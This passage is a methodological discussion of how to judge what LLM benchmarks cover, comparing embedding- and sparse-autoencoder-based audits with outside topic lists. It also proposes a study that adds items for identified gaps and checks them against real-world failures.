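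*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings to choose a new mix of existing items. It took questions that people had asked on the web and replaced each with the most similar item from a pool of 18 benchmarks. The resulting 4,000 items ranked models much as Chatbot Arena did, with a correlation of 0.93, and a harder selection of 1,000 items reached 0.96. These were the highest correlations among the benchmarks the paper compared.

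They also found that 10 of 13 general benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5 with Arena ratings, compared with only 1 of 8 specialised ones. Broad content therefore seems to help predict a broad popularity ranking. But MixEval can select only existing items. If someone on the web asked for help writing a tactful email, the nearest item might be a multiple-choice question about manners. Selecting it would bring the benchmark's topics closer to those of real requests, but wouldn't test whether models can write emails.

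Benchmarks do change after experts review them. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions. The experts flagged 19 for revision and two for removal. The paper excluded all 21 and recalculated every model's accuracy on the remaining 359 without running the models again. Removing questions takes little work because the models' existing answers to the rest can be reused. New questions require writers, checkers and another run of every model, which may be why nobody has published a test of adding them.

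### Content and answering processes

People who design educational tests distinguish several kinds of evidence about what a test measures. Evidence from content shows whether the items represent the subject, which a teacher can judge by reading the exam. Evidence from answering processes shows whether test-takers use the intended ability to reach their answers, which a teacher can judge only by watching students work or asking them to explain their reasoning. On the thread problem, for example, a model that works out the percentage gets the same score as one that has memorised "40", but only the first uses the intended process.

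Embeddings of items clearly provide evidence about content. Bohacek and colleagues' main analysis and the Qwen team's both left out the model's replies, so their sparse-autoencoder features describe how the model represented the question before it produced an answer. Although these features come from inside the model, they provide less evidence about the answering process than they appear to.

Recording features during the answer would help, but it wouldn't show which of them the answer depended on. A feature for percentages could be active even in a model that was reciting "40" from memory. To find out what the answer depends on, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The Ability Impact Scores, for example, measure what a model loses when researchers damage part of it. The simplest test here would be to change the number of dark blue spools. A model that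 still answered "40" would probably have memorised the problem.

Feature coverage can support a claim such as "this benchmark contains few items about compilers". To claim that a benchmark measures software engineering, researchers also need evidence about how models solve the items and whether their scores predict how well they do software engineering outside the benchmark.

### Where the list should come from

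Even a statement about a benchmark's content requires a list of what the benchmark should contain. A feature dictionary can't provide that list, because it contains whatever features helped reconstruct one model's activations. Bohacek and colleagues used a language model to pick out critical features, but it could select only from those in the dictionary.

*ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for academic papers, shows how coverage can be measured against an outside list. It took 1,682 topics from a classification of computing research published by the ACM, a professional society, and kept the 1,631 that matched a computer-science category on the preprint site arXiv. The released benchmark has 1,111 queries on 373 of those topics, or 23%. Anyone can look up which topics are missing or argue that the classification is out of date, and training a new autoencoder doesn't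 change the 23% figure.

Research on software tests suggests that the choice of list matters in practice. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of the written request for a program its tests cover, using a language model's attention to link the two. Tests written to increase this kind of coverage found about 30% more faults than tests written to increase code coverage. Covering more of the request also helped independently of the number of tests. The request determines what the tests should cover, and the model's internals only help to measure how much of it they do cover. Feature audits could likewise start from a written description of what a benchmark should test and use the model's features only to help measure coverage.

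Outside lists also have gaps, especially for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, for example with fixed prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks. Five test for problems known from other areas of machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for unforeseen risks. Only 72 of the 210 list the risks they leave out.

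A feature audit could show that one of the 170 benchmarks contains few prompts about privacy, for example. It would be much less likely to show that the benchmark should also test whether groups of AI agents copy one another's mistakes. That behaviour arises only when several agents interact, so a single prompt may contain no trace of it.

Features can still suggest additions to a list. If a model has a feature for asking users for more information and no benchmark item activates it, a developer may realise that the benchmark never tests whether the model knows when to ask, and someone then has to decide whether it should. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks document their known blind spots, and a feature audit could supply candidates.

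### When the prompt says little about the task

Many newer benchmarks give an AI agent a goal and let it work with tools for minutes or hours. The prompt may describe very little of what the agent has to do. Two coding tasks could have the same prompt, "Make the failing test pass", even though one requires correcting a misspelled variable and the other requires finding out why two processes occasionally overwrite each other's data. The prompts would have identical embeddings and activate identical features, so one of the tasks would look redundant in an audit of the prompts.

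An auditor could embed the full transcript instead, or record features throughout the agent's work. But a transcript depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent that gives up after reading one file never reaches the difficult part, so its transcript makes the task seem to involve only reading. A better agent may find a shortcut and skip the part the task's makers wanted to test.

Differences in length already distort comparisons of short items, and they are a much bigger problem for long tasks. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000, whatever the subject, will appear in almost every transcript of 100,000 tokens. If an audit counts a feature as covered whenever it appears, almost every long task will seem to cover almost everything.

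A better starting point is to describe the work that successful solutions have in common. The auditor could collect successful transcripts from several agents and note which files they changed, which tools they used and which obstacles they overcame. A step that appears in every successful attempt is probably necessary, though the agents may all share an unnecessary habit. The auditor could test whether a step is necessary by removing a tool or fixing an obstacle in advance.

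Transcripts can also provide evidence about ability that scores leave out. For example, two agents could both complete every task, while one repeatedly broke things and repaired them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes a method for benchmarks on which scores no longer separate models. It uses transcripts from reference models whose abilities are already known to estimate a new model's ability from its transcripts on the same benchmark. Someone still has to establish what the reference models' ability estimates mean.

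### A test of new items

To find out whether audits lead to better benchmarks, researchers could start with an existing coding benchmark and have engineers list the kinds of work it should cover. Three auditors would then name ten gaps each. One would use model features, one would compare embeddings of the items with those of real requests, and one would read the items alongside the engineers' list. Researchers would draw a fourth set of ten at random from the list. The auditors would publish their gaps, and their predictions of which models would do badly on them, before anyone wrote new items.

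Writers who didn't know where each gap came from would then write items for all the gaps. As a control, they would also write new items on subjects that the benchmark already covers well. The study needs this control because models can't have trained on the new items, and the writers may make them harder than the old ones. Engineers could match the two groups of new items for difficulty by timing how long people take to solve them. Matching them by models' scores would hide the weaknesses that the study is looking for.

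About 30 models from several companies would then attempt all the items. Their overall scores might hardly change. If items for one gap make up 5% of the expanded benchmark, a model that scores 20 points lower on them than an otherwise equal rival will score only one point lower overall. The researchers should therefore rank the models on the gap items alone and compare that ranking with the original one. If the two agree as closely as the control-item ranking and the original do, the original benchmark didn't miss a difference between these models by leaving out the gap items.

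Adding questions about history that MMLU leaves out, such as the Arab Spring, might well leave the order of the models unchanged, because scores on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro rise and fall almost together. The questions would still be worth adding for someone who wants to know how well a model answers questions about the modern Middle East.

The study would need many items for each gap. With 100 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 400 items the margin is still about 4. Ten gaps with 400 items each would be expensive, so a first study might have to cover only two or three gaps from each source.

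The researchers should also check whether the new items predict failures in real use. They could collect real requests of the same kinds and have engineers mark each model's failures without seeing its benchmark results. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the original benchmark, 12% of the control items and 28% of the new compiler items. If it also fails on 30% of real compiler requests, the audit has found a weakness that the original benchmark missed. If it fails on only 11% of them, the new items are probably harder than the compiler work people need done.

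Tools that search directly for failures would be strong alternatives to these audits. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates test cases to find a model's failures, then groups them. It found many more groups than existing benchmarks did, and only a small share of the groups contained failures from both sources. But items chosen because a model fails on them will exaggerate how often it fails in practice. The researchers would need to use such a tool only to identify the gaps, then have the same writers produce ordinary items to fill them.

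Gaps identified from features might predict real failures better than randomly chosen topics do, but no better than gaps a person finds by reading the items. In that case, features would be useful mainly for saving that person's time. They would be more valuable if they led to failures that neither the reader nor the embeddings had found.
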